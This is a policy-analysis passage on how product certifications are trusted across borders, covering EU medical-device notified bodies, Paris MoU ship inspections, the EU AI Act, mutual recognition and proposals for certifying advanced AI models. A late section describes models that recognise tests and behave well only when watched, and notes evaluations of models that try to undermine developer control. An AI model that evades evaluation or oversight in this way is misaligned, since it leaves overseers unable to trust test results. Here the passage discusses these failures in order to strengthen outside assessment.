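The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from a peak of around 80 to 58, according to Clinica's *More Notified Bodies Bite The Dust*. Team-NB, the certifiers' own association, gave three causes in *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out* (2015): some bodies could not meet the new rules, some left after an inspection, and others merged. The drop therefore does not measure how many bad certifiers lost their licences.

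The stricter Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, required every notified body to qualify again. Only 11 had done so by February 2020, according to *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*. By February 2026 there were 53, including those that assess only diagnostic tests (Gesundheit Österreich, 2026). The law bans notified bodies from advising a manufacturer on a device they assess and requires national authorities to review samples of the bodies' clinical assessments, but manufacturers still choose and pay the bodies.

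The usual time to certify a manufacturer's quality system rose from 6–12 months in 2023 to 13–18 months in 2025, and initial certification costs about €80,000 per implant, according to *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques*, which also reports that large American manufacturers have withdrawn thumb and wrist implants from Europe. A 2024 survey of 211 manufacturers found that large companies had cut launches of new devices in the EU by 33% and small ones by 19%, according to *Reforming medical device regulation in Europe*.

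Certifiers are responsible for only part of the delay. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that a file spends 58% of the process with the manufacturer. *Conformity Assessment of Medical Devices*, written from a notified body's point of view, reports that three-quarters of notified bodies say the files they receive are at most half complete. Manufacturers also have an interest in blaming the law when they drop an unprofitable product.

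The benefits are harder to measure. GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* reports that by February 2025 notified bodies had issued 12,177 certificates under the new law and refused 650 applications, a refusal rate of about 5% of decided cases. But in a later survey, nearly two-thirds of refusals were for incomplete files or devices outside the body's remit, so the rate is a poor measure of how many dangerous products the bodies stop. *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification* reports that only 13 of 40 bodies replied when researchers asked about their decisions on high-risk devices from 2012 to 2021.

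The shortage may have weakened the incentive that the sham hip exposed, because a notified body with a year-long queue has less need to please any single client. But a small body may still depend heavily on a few manufacturers. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) shows that two of its 41 members had issued more than 1,000 certificates each, while half had issued 68 or fewer.

### Flags, classification societies and port inspections

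Shipping has had the same problem for longer. Every merchant ship registers in a state and flies its flag. That state's law governs the ship's safety and crew wherever it sails. An open registry accepts ships whose owners live elsewhere, and critics call its flag a flag of convenience. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run the largest open registries.

These states have few inspectors of their own nearby, so they authorise private classification societies to survey the ships. The societies began in the 18th century by grading ships for insurers. Today a shipowner chooses a flag, then a society from those the flag state accepts, and pays both.

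Port inspections are the main check. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), 27 maritime authorities in Europe and Canada inspect foreign ships that call at their ports. They can detain a ship until its owner repairs serious faults, and ban repeat offenders from the region. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections, 688 detentions and 19 bans for the year.

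The Paris MoU also sorts flags into white, grey and black lists. The limits in its tables correspond to a benchmark detention rate of 7%, with an allowance for chance. At that rate, Panama's 5,731 inspections over three years would have led to about 401 detentions. The allowance is 1.645 × √(5,731 × 0.07 × 0.93) + 0.5, or about 32, so a flag with that many inspections can have up to 369 detentions and still be on the white list, and Panama had 338.

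| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,610 | 46 | 1.8% | White |
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

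Open registries differ greatly. Malta's record is about as good as Britain's, while inspectors detained ships registered in Cameroon more than ten times as often. The Paris MoU's white list is also less selective than its name suggests, since it includes Panama, whose detention rate is well above the overall 4.0%. The Paris MoU plans to change its ranking method in July 2027.

The lists affect a registry's income. A ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list and has undergone an audit by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. Low-risk ships face inspection every two to three years, compared with every five or six months for high-risk ships. Delays in port are expensive, so shipowners have a reason to pay for a flag with a good record. Romano's argument about reputation applies here, with host states penalizing a bad record through more frequent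 inspections.

The figures are weaker evidence that open registries have improved shipping as a whole. The detention rate fell from about 3.9% in 2016 and 2017 to 2.9% in 2020, then rose to 4.3% in 2022 and was 4.2% in 2025. Inspectors pick riskier ships more often, so these rates do not describe the average ship. The pandemic also disrupted inspections. But the Paris MoU thinks the recent level may be a sign of falling standards, and it found no single type of fault that explained the rise.

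Bad ships may also have moved to other flags instead of improving. If Panama turns away a rusty tanker and Cameroon accepts it, Panama's record improves but shipping is no safer. From 2023 to 2025, the ten flags on the black list accounted for about 5% of inspections but 20% of detentions.

Port inspectors grade certifiers as well as flags. In 2018 they attributed 97 of 566 detentions to faults in the work of classification societies and similar bodies, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*. The 2025 ranking rates 11 of these organisations high, 18 medium and three low. The Paris MoU also reports a measurable decline in the quality of some of them, and shipowners, insurers and flag states can act on that warning.

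Port inspections miss ships that avoid the ports. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that sail past its members' coasts without stopping, and of false flags and forged certificates. Similarly, a host cannot control model weights once they have been released.

### Who pays, who checks and who can refuse

| | Gujarat experiment | EU medical devices | Ships in Paris MoU ports |
|---|---|---|---|
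| Who chooses the certifier | Researchers, at random | The manufacturer | The shipowner, from those the flag state accepts |
| Who pays | A central pool | The manufacturer | The shipowner |
| Who checks the certifier | Engineering colleges, through repeat measurements | National authorities, with joint assessments | Flag states, and port inspectors who publish rankings |
| What the host can do | No foreign host; the local regulator can close the plant | Take an unsafe device off its market | Inspect, detain or ban the ship |

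Shipping shows that a host can limit the damage from a lax certifier without changing who chooses or pays it. The host's inspectors can board a ship and see many of its faults, such as a broken fire door. A hospital cannot easily see what gel is inside an implant, so European patients depended much more on the certifier. Advanced AI falls between the two. A host's experts could test a model on sale in their country, but they would need the developer's cooperation to examine how it was trained or how the company uses it internally.

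Port inspection also benefits from a large number of cases. The Paris MoU does not rank a flag with fewer than 30 inspections in three years, because so few are weak evidence of its quality. If a certifier of advanced AI wrongly passed 7% of models on average and assessed only five, it would have a 70% chance of making no mistakes. A public ranking would therefore be slow to expose a careless certifier, including any licensed private regulator that governments created. Repeating a certifier's tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat, could reveal poor work before an accident happens.

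## Which AI assessments are accepted across borders today?

The EU's AI Act lets a company have an AI system assessed once and then sell it in all 27 member states, as EU law already does for medical devices. The arrangement is largely untested because the requirements that assessors will check take effect only in December 2027 and August 2028. Beyond the EU, governments compare methods and test models together, but no treaty in force appears to require one country to accept another's assessment under an AI law.

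### Which systems need an outside assessor

Most high-risk systems need only their maker's own assessment. These include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams, scores borrowers or protects a power grid, according to the marked-up text of the amended Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The maker checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. By signing, the maker takes legal responsibility for compliance, but no regulator or certifier has to review this documentation before the system goes on sale.

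Biometric systems are the main exception. They include systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. A maker may assess such a system itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards officially endorsed by the EU) or common specifications issued by the European Commission. Otherwise it must hire a notified body of its choice. If neither standards nor specifications exist in December 2027, every maker of a biometric system will need a notified body. When the buyer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public supervisor takes the notified body's place, so the maker cannot choose its assessor.

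AI inside products such as lifts, toys and medical devices follows the assessment procedure in each product's own law, with the AI requirements added. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's national accreditation body, criticise this design in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, which analyses the Act as it stood before the amendment. They found that an AI component counted as high-risk only if the product law already required an outside assessor, even though adding AI can make a previously safe product more dangerous. One of their examples is custom-made diagnostic software that could contribute to a patient's death. Medical device law puts this software in the highest risk class but requires no outside assessment because it is not an implant. The AI Act therefore did not treat it as high-risk.

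Jacobs and colleagues also pointed out that several product procedures involve no audit of the maker's quality management, which matters for software that changes after sale. The July amendment appears to close that gap by requiring one for high-risk AI in these products. It also confirms that a maker does not need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product law lets makers assess themselves when they follow standards, they must also follow standards for the AI requirements to do so.

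| System | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from | Longest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses | The maker | 2 December 2027 | None issued |
| Biometrics, with standards or common specifications fully applied | The maker or a notified body | 2 December 2027 | Four years, from a notified body |
| Other biometrics | A notified body | 2 December 2027 | Four years |
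| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 | Five years |
| General-purpose models | Nobody; the AI Office supervises them | Already in force | None issued |

The European Commission's *Article 44* lets a notified body renew a certificate after reassessing the system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment at once. But if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A three-year-old certificate's usefulness to a buyer therefore depends partly on how broadly the maker described future changes.

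### Appointing and removing a notified body

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to the authority of the member state where it is established. That authority checks its competence, its independence from the companies it assesses and its liability insurance. The organisation may not sell consultancy services that would compromise its judgement. *Notification*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the state then informs the European Commission and the other member states, a step that EU law calls notification.

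The other states have two weeks to object if the body holds an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence. The body can start work if nobody objects; otherwise the Commission decides. Two weeks is short compared with the 60 days the EU and the United States give each other to review a new laboratory under their 1998 agreement. Since the PIP scandal, EU law on medical devices has also required officials from other states to join the inspection, but the AI Act does not. A state that wanted to attract certifiers could therefore designate a weak one and expect little scrutiny beyond the paperwork.

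The checks are stronger after a body has been designated. The Commission must investigate where there is reason to doubt a body's competence, and if the member state fails to act on its findings, the Commission can suspend or withdraw the designation itself. Notified bodies must also tell each other which approvals they have refused or withdrawn. This makes it harder for a developer to apply to one body after another until one approves, provided the next body takes its competitor's refusal seriously.

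Withdrawing a notified body's designation doesn't immediately cancel the certificates it has issued. The authority must ensure that improperly issued certificates are suspended or withdrawn. The rest can stay valid for nine months, and sometimes longer, if another notified body takes responsibility for the systems and the state where the maker has its registered office confirms that they pose no risk. This protects makers from an assessor's failure, but it leaves a safety judgement to a government that may want to keep the jobs the maker provides.

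### Too few assessors so far

Member states have been slow to set up this system. They were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most behind schedule a week before the deadline. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states had still not appointed the authorities that would approve assessors of AI-enabled medical devices. The news site Ad Hoc News, citing the European Parliament, reported that no notified bodies were available by early 2026. That report is secondhand, but it fits the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), whose recitals mention late national frameworks for conformity assessment. It remains uncertain how many bodies have been designated since then and how they are distributed between countries.

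The shortage should be easier to solve for products than for biometrics. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices or lifts can check the AI requirements too, if their authority has verified that they have the necessary independence and skills. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and the July amendment lets them use a single application where the product law provides for one. Biometric systems have no similar group of experienced certifiers. If only two or three bodies qualify by December 2027, makers will have little chance to shop for a lenient one, but they may face long queues, as makers of medical devices did.

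### A passport that hosts can interrupt

Suppose an Estonian notified body certifies an emotion-recognition system made by Pellworth, the hypothetical AI developer. Pellworth can then attach the CE mark and sell the system throughout the EU without another assessment. The maker of a hiring tool gets the same access by declaring its own compliance, without a certificate. Most high-risk systems follow this second route, so their makers don't need a certifier, lenient or otherwise, and protection depends on the makers' honesty and on inspections after sale.

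The Act gives host states more power over these systems than financial law gives them over a licensed crypto firm. If France suspects that Pellworth's system is unsafe, it doesn't have to ask Estonia to act first:

1. The French authority evaluates the system. It can demand the documentation and the training and testing data, and also the source code if the other evidence proves insufficient.
2. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders Pellworth to correct or withdraw it, normally within 15 working days at most.
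3. If Pellworth doesn't comply, France bans the system from its own market and informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. The other states and the Commission have three months to object. If none does, the Act treats the French ban as justified, and every member state must restrict the system.
5. If Estonia objects, the Commission decides within six months of France's notice. Its decision either extends the restriction across the EU or obliges France to lift the ban.

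France can act even against a system that complies with the Act if it still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, much as a port inspector can detain a certified ship. But regulators must first notice the fault, and discrimination by a hiring tool is harder to see than a ship's broken fire door. These powers also apply only after people have begun using the system.

A state can also let a system onto its market before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting lives. That permission is temporary and covers only the state's territory. The other states and the Commission have 15 days to object, and the Commission can have the permission withdrawn.

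Assessments under the EU's AI Act are not yet accepted throughout Europe's single market. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the law, noted that the Act was still under scrutiny for inclusion in the agreement that extends much EU market law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Until those countries adopt the Act, an assessor in Oslo cannot become a notified body under it in the ordinary way.

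### Why general-purpose models have no certificate

The Act defines conformity assessment as a procedure for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model is not itself a system. Pellworth's model becomes part of a system when somebody builds it into a product such as a hiring tool. No notified body examines the model on its own, and the model gets no certificate or CE mark that another country could recognise.

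The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models for the whole EU. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model crosses the threshold for systemic risk, but doesn't need permission to release it. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers have applied since August 2026. If the AI Office examines a model and takes no action, that doesn't count as approval.

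Since August 2026 the AI Office has also been the only supervisor of most AI systems built on their maker's own model. If Pellworth sells a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office supervises both the tool and the model. If a Dutch start-up builds a similar tool on Pellworth's model, national authorities supervise the start-up, and they can ask the AI Office for information about the model if Pellworth withholds it. Even when the same company makes the model and the system, national authorities supervise some systems, including AI in medical devices and critical infrastructure, and tools that banks or police forces provide.

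Under central supervision, a host state can no longer act alone. A French authority worried about Pellworth's hiring tool has to send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to decide whether to use its powers. The Office has little financial reason to please developers, because fines go into the EU's general budget. It can also recover its supervision costs from companies that break the rules.

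The amended Act makes the AI Office responsible for any outside assessment needed by a system it supervises. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the task immediately if it performs badly. The developer still pays the notified body directly but apparently no longer chooses it. Taking away that choice was part of the remedy that worked in Gujarat, where researchers assigned the auditors and also paid them from a common pool. The change will affect few companies at first, because biometric systems are the main group that both needs outside assessment and can come under the AI Office.

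### Foreign assessors

A laboratory in Tokyo or Boston can assess systems under the AI Act only if the EU has an agreement with its country. According to the European Commission's *Article 39*, the laboratory must also meet the requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. It would test against the EU's rules, not local ones.

*Recital 127* urges the European Commission to pursue such agreements and links them to the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duty of its own. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade is also cautious, asking members to accept foreign assessments "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the results offer equivalent assurance.

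No mutual recognition agreement in force appears to cover the EU's AI Act. The EU's existing agreements list particular sectors and laws, so one that covers medical devices would probably need an update before a foreign body could check a diagnostic scanner against the AI requirements. The EU has also had little to negotiate about, since it is still appointing its own assessors and finishing its standards.

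Foreign certifiers can also qualify through a subsidiary, because a notified body must be established under a member state's law but can have a foreign owner. A Boston company, for example, can set up a subsidiary in Dublin and apply there. Before Brexit, the British standards group BSI similarly obtained a Dutch designation so that it could keep certifying medical devices for the EU. Certifiers can therefore choose a home state, as developers do. A notified body may also subcontract part of an assessment if its client agrees, but it remains fully responsible and must ensure that the subcontractor meets the same requirements.

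### What earlier agreements achieved

The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States had uneven results. Its annexes on telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic interference were used regularly. The American telecoms regulator was already starting to let private bodies certify equipment, so accepting European bodies was a small step. The annex on electrical safety never became operational because the American workplace safety agency wanted to approve European laboratories itself. The medical devices annex never took full effect either.

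The original annex on inspections of drug factories also failed, but the two sides put a new one into force in 2017, after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had begun observing in 2014 how European inspectorates audited each other. The FDA recognised the inspectorates individually, starting with eight countries that November and reaching all 28 member states in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement was signed. Malta was in the first group, while Germany had to wait until the last weeks. This suggests that a small state can earn a large host's trust if the host can watch its inspectors at work.

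AI looks more like the difficult annexes than the easy ones. Two laboratories testing a radio against an interference limit should get nearly the same number, but Europe doesn't yet have agreed tests for many of the AI Act's requirements. An agreement with the United States would also be lopsided. American bodies could issue certificates that Europe requires, but European bodies would gain no comparable power, because no US federal law requires approval of AI systems. In August 2025 the two sides committed to facilitate assessments in more industrial sectors under the 1998 agreement, but they did not mention AI in that commitment.

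Recognition can lapse without anyone cancelling a treaty, as it did for Swiss medical devices. These had moved freely into the EU under an agreement in force since 2002. When the EU's new medical device law began to apply on 26 May 2021, the agreement's medical chapter had to be updated to refer to it. The EU declined to update the chapter without a wider deal on its relationship with Switzerland, and Switzerland abandoned talks on that deal the same day. Swiss manufacturers then needed a representative and an importer inside the EU, and Switzerland's only notified body for medical devices lost its status there. Switzerland continued to accept devices with EU certificates because its hospitals needed them.

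Switzerland lost EU recognition for medical devices because the EU used market access as leverage in a broader negotiation, not because Swiss devices had become less safe. This risk is different from losing recognition over a careless assessor. The update signed in March 2026 is meant to restore recognition for medical devices once it takes effect. Countries that sign an AI agreement with the EU could face the same problem, since the EU amended its AI Act about two years after adopting it, and each such change could leave a treaty out of date.

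Britain and Switzerland signed a mutual recognition agreement on conformity assessment on 11 December 2025. According to the UK Parliament's *Agreement, done at Bern on 11 December 2025, between the United Kingdom*, the UK government laid it before both Houses on 14 September 2026, and the first period for objections was due to end on 16 November. Neither country has a general AI law that requires certification, so there are currently no AI certificates to recognise under the treaty. The treaty gives Swiss and British assessors no rights in the EU.

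### AI clauses in trade agreements

Several recent trade agreements mention AI, but their commitments are weak. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore agreed to "endeavour to promote" ethical and governance frameworks for AI. Singapore's digital agreements with Australia and Britain also provide for cooperation on AI governance. None of these clauses requires an authority to accept a partner's AI test reports.

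Source code rules in the same kind of agreement have firmer effects. Many stop a government from demanding a company's code as a condition of selling software in its market. Negotiators wrote them to protect trade secrets, but a broad ban could prevent a host from examining an AI system properly. Some agreements therefore include exceptions. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, for example, lets a regulator require source code for a specific investigation or inspection. A country that wants to check foreign assessments needs an exception that covers routine testing as well as investigations after an accident.

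### Acceptance without a treaty

Accreditation is the oldest of the softer arrangements. Each EU state has a single national accreditation body, and EU law requires authorities in other member states to accept the accreditations of any such body that has passed peer review. The bodies' European association has recommended ISO/IEC 17065 as a standard for assessors under the AI Act, but Jacobs and colleagues note that such recommendations are not legally binding. Worldwide, accreditation bodies have agreed to treat each other's work as equivalent, but they can't bind governments. Accreditation may persuade a French buyer that a Singaporean laboratory is competent, but it doesn't make the laboratory a notified body.

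Companies can also obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. An auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed risks and followed its own procedures. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025. The auditor does not certify that any particular model is safe, so a certified company could still release a model with a dangerous flaw.

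Under the EU's AI Act, only harmonised standards and the Commission's common specifications can create a legal presumption of compliance, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not. Other lawmakers can give the certificate more weight. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation while substantially following the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, or another recognised framework. A company could argue that ISO/IEC 42001 qualifies. If it does, the certificate would have legal value because Texas chose to give it some, much as the EU decides on equivalence in financial services.

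Governments have also mapped their frameworks onto each other. In 2023 Singapore and NIST published a comparison of Singapore's AI Verify testing framework with NIST's risk framework. A company can use it to see which documents serve both frameworks. This saves work but satisfies no legal duty. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's charitable arm, observes that companies don't know which standards to follow or which firms to hire to check their compliance. It recommends deliberate overlap between countries' rules, partly to stop companies from shopping for a regulator. Overlap helps with that only if the shared rules are strict enough and somebody enforces them.

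Joint testing comes closest to one government relying on another's technical work. In 2024, the British and American AI institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, before its release, OpenAI's o1. A wider network of government institutes, launched that November, has run shared exercises on how models perform in different languages and how safely AI agents behave. The institutes found that small differences in method could change the results, which matters to any country considering whether to depend on another's findings. Developers gave access voluntarily, and passing the tests gave them no right to sell a model in any country.

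| Arrangement | What it confirms | Legal effect in another country |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An assessor is competent | Binding on authorities within the EU; elsewhere the host decides |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A company manages AI systematically | None unless the host's law provides for it |
| Mapping between frameworks | Two sets of requirements overlap | None |
| Joint government testing | How a model performed in particular tests | None, though a regulator may use the results as evidence |

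Many governments would struggle to check a foreign assessment even if a treaty gave them the right to. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led a study of 24 countries, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, for the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation. It found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. The study relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential testing. It recommends coordinating model evaluations to produce comparable evidence that others can review. This would let a country with few experts see how a foreign assessor reached its conclusion.

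## Could a certificate for an advanced AI model serve as a passport?

A passport for AI models would let a developer have a model assessed once and then sell it in many countries. Researchers and American legislators have proposed several systems that could issue such certificates or do a similar job, and they differ in how they would treat a lax jurisdiction. They all share the practical problem that a developer may change a model a few weeks after it is assessed.

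### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. It would check that a country had written minimum safety standards into its law and that its regulator could enforce them. The national regulator would then license the training of large models, the companies that train them, and big data centres.

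Suppose Sandmark, the invented small state that approves models for sale abroad, keeps passing models it should fail. The organisation could withdraw Sandmark's certification. Member states would then refuse products that rely on AI from Sandmark, and could stop selling it AI chips. No host would have to prove a particular model was dangerous, which helps when Sandmark and the developer hold all the test records. The US Federal Aviation Administration already does something similar with airlines. It checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and if a country falls short, the agency can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

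International sanctions are often weak because each government hopes that another will take on the burden of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Every member's law would then cut off uncertified countries by default, and avoiding enforcement would take political effort. They cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

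Trager and colleagues concede that the stricter version could unravel if a key state left. A more basic problem is that the leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China. Members could shut out Sandmark with little loss, but shutting out American AI would deprive their own companies of software they use every day. The threat of exclusion would therefore work better against small states than against the two countries whose laxity would matter most. Border enforcement would also be hard, because a customs officer can turn back an aircraft part but can't easily tell which model wrote the software inside it.

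Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the system's structure within six months of a global summit, but three years later the system is still a proposal.

### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) would let each country decide whose assessments it accepts. Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show they achieved those results. Developers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. Clark works at Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee.

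In one example, seven private regulators assess facial recognition software. Three audit a developer's training data, three run statistical tests on the finished software, and one uses panels of people, like juries. Country A licenses all seven. Country B rejects the one that uses panels, and country C rejects the three that look only at training data. A developer that hires one of the data auditors can sell in A and B, while one that hires a statistical tester can sell in all three countries.

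Under this system, Sandmark could license anyone it liked without giving them access to any other market. But Hadfield and Clark also expect some governments to adopt mutual recognition, and suggest that a poorer country could rely on the oversight of richer ones, so one country's bad licensing decision could still affect others.

Developers might also pick the most lenient regulator on the list. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, not strictness, because each must meet the government's targets to keep its licence. That is plausible where officials can count results, such as car accidents. It is less convincing for their advanced AI example, in which private regulators test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. An expert group would judge whether the regulators' testing "warrants high confidence" that the model is safe. Ideally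 there would be no attacks to count, so the experts would have to judge methods instead of results.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the system fails if governments don't pay for proper oversight. They cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government supervision before the 2008 financial crisis, and the underfunded American oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They also warn that a field with only two or three developers would struggle to support several competing regulators.

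The two first published the idea in 2019. American legislators have since taken up a version that is mostly voluntary.

### American verification bills and deference clauses

Fathom, an organisation that promotes this version, calls the private assessors independent verification organisations. A government would set safety goals and authorise the assessors, and AI companies could apply to an assessor for a seal of approval.

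California has gone furthest among the states. Its legislature passed SB 813 on 30 August 2026 and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. As described in a June summary published by CalMatters, the bill would give a state agency until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating the assessors, which would have to report every year. Fathom announced that Connecticut's legislature passed a bill in May that includes a voluntary pilot scheme.

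Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would originally have added several sections on verification organisations to the state's code. The version that the governor signed in April instead orders a commission to study the idea (Fathom 2026).

One weakness of a voluntary seal is that a reckless developer need not apply for it. A developer that does apply would probably choose its own assessor, and Gujarat's auditors reported false pollution readings under that arrangement. The power to remove bad assessors would help if officials were willing to use it. A California Assembly analysis of another version of the scheme describes procedures for suspending auditors or ending their registration.

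A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would give verifiers a duty to people other than their clients. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, federally licensed verifiers would monitor the most powerful models for catastrophic risk. If a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, the verifier would have to notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states, who could go to court. The draft has not become law. Verifiers' warnings would go to American officials, so a foreign host state would need a separate agreement to receive them.

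California and New York can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, an arrangement closer to the EU's equivalence decisions. California must withdraw its acceptance if the federal rule weakens, so a lax federal regulator would not automatically lower protection there. This safeguard depends on state officials being prepared to call the federal rule inadequate and face the political consequences.

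In practice these clauses do little to help developers, because they do not cover the approval of models and Davis Polk found no suitable federal rule to follow. The set of differing state laws is also growing. The law firm Steptoe (2026) lists an Illinois AI safety act among the year's new laws.

### Why a model is harder to certify than a fund or an implant

A fund's custodian either holds the shares or doesn't, and the gel in a breast implant stays the same after sale. But Pellworth, the hypothetical developer, may update its model every three months. If certification took 13 to 18 months, as it usually does for European medical device makers, Pellworth would release four to six updates before its first version was certified.

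Testing only what has changed would be quicker, but further training can alter behaviour the developer didn't mean to change. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, recommend emphasising criteria of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and revising the technical criteria as AI changes. A certificate for Pellworth's procedures could remain valid after an update, but it would not show whether the new version was dangerous, which is what a host most needs to know.

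A model's behaviour also depends on what people connect it to. An assessor may test a model that only answers questions, and a customer may then give it a web browser and a programming environment and let it work unattended for a week. A useful certificate would therefore have to list the tools, permissions and safeguards that the assessor tested it with. Even then, ordinary testing misses rare failures. If a model gives dangerous help once in 10,000 attempts, an assessor who makes 1,000 attempts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. If users make a million similar attempts a day, it will happen about 100 times daily.

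Precise tests are easier for another country to accept, but they go out of date quickly. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires one bank of at least 500 questions a model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Two laboratories could easily agree on the score. But once developers know the questions, they can train a model to pass. A good score is also weak evidence that the model will withstand tricks for getting round refusals that people invent after the test.

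Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a model behaves badly in 5% of real cases but behaves well whenever it detects a test, and it detects nine tests out of ten. The assessor will record bad behaviour in only 0.5% of tests, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the assessor more confident in that figure but would not correct it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. The others are that a model may cause harm inside the company before its release, and that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo carries out such assessments, so it has an interest in companies buying more of them. Still, a test just before release cannot prevent something that went wrong months earlier.

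Distance makes all these faults harder to correct. People injured far from where a model was approved may never learn which version was involved, so their complaints may not reach the authority that approved it.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

Assessors have recently gained much better access to developers. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to that of its employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff received workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information but can't veto publication.

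OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower terms. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

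Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said these terms fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

Outside review can change what a company tells the public. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic report on whether AI that automates research could lead to catastrophe. The second took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

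A later case shows what a host state can miss if it sees only the published documents. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two but called a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

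A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, declined to supply the full report or the missing information because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

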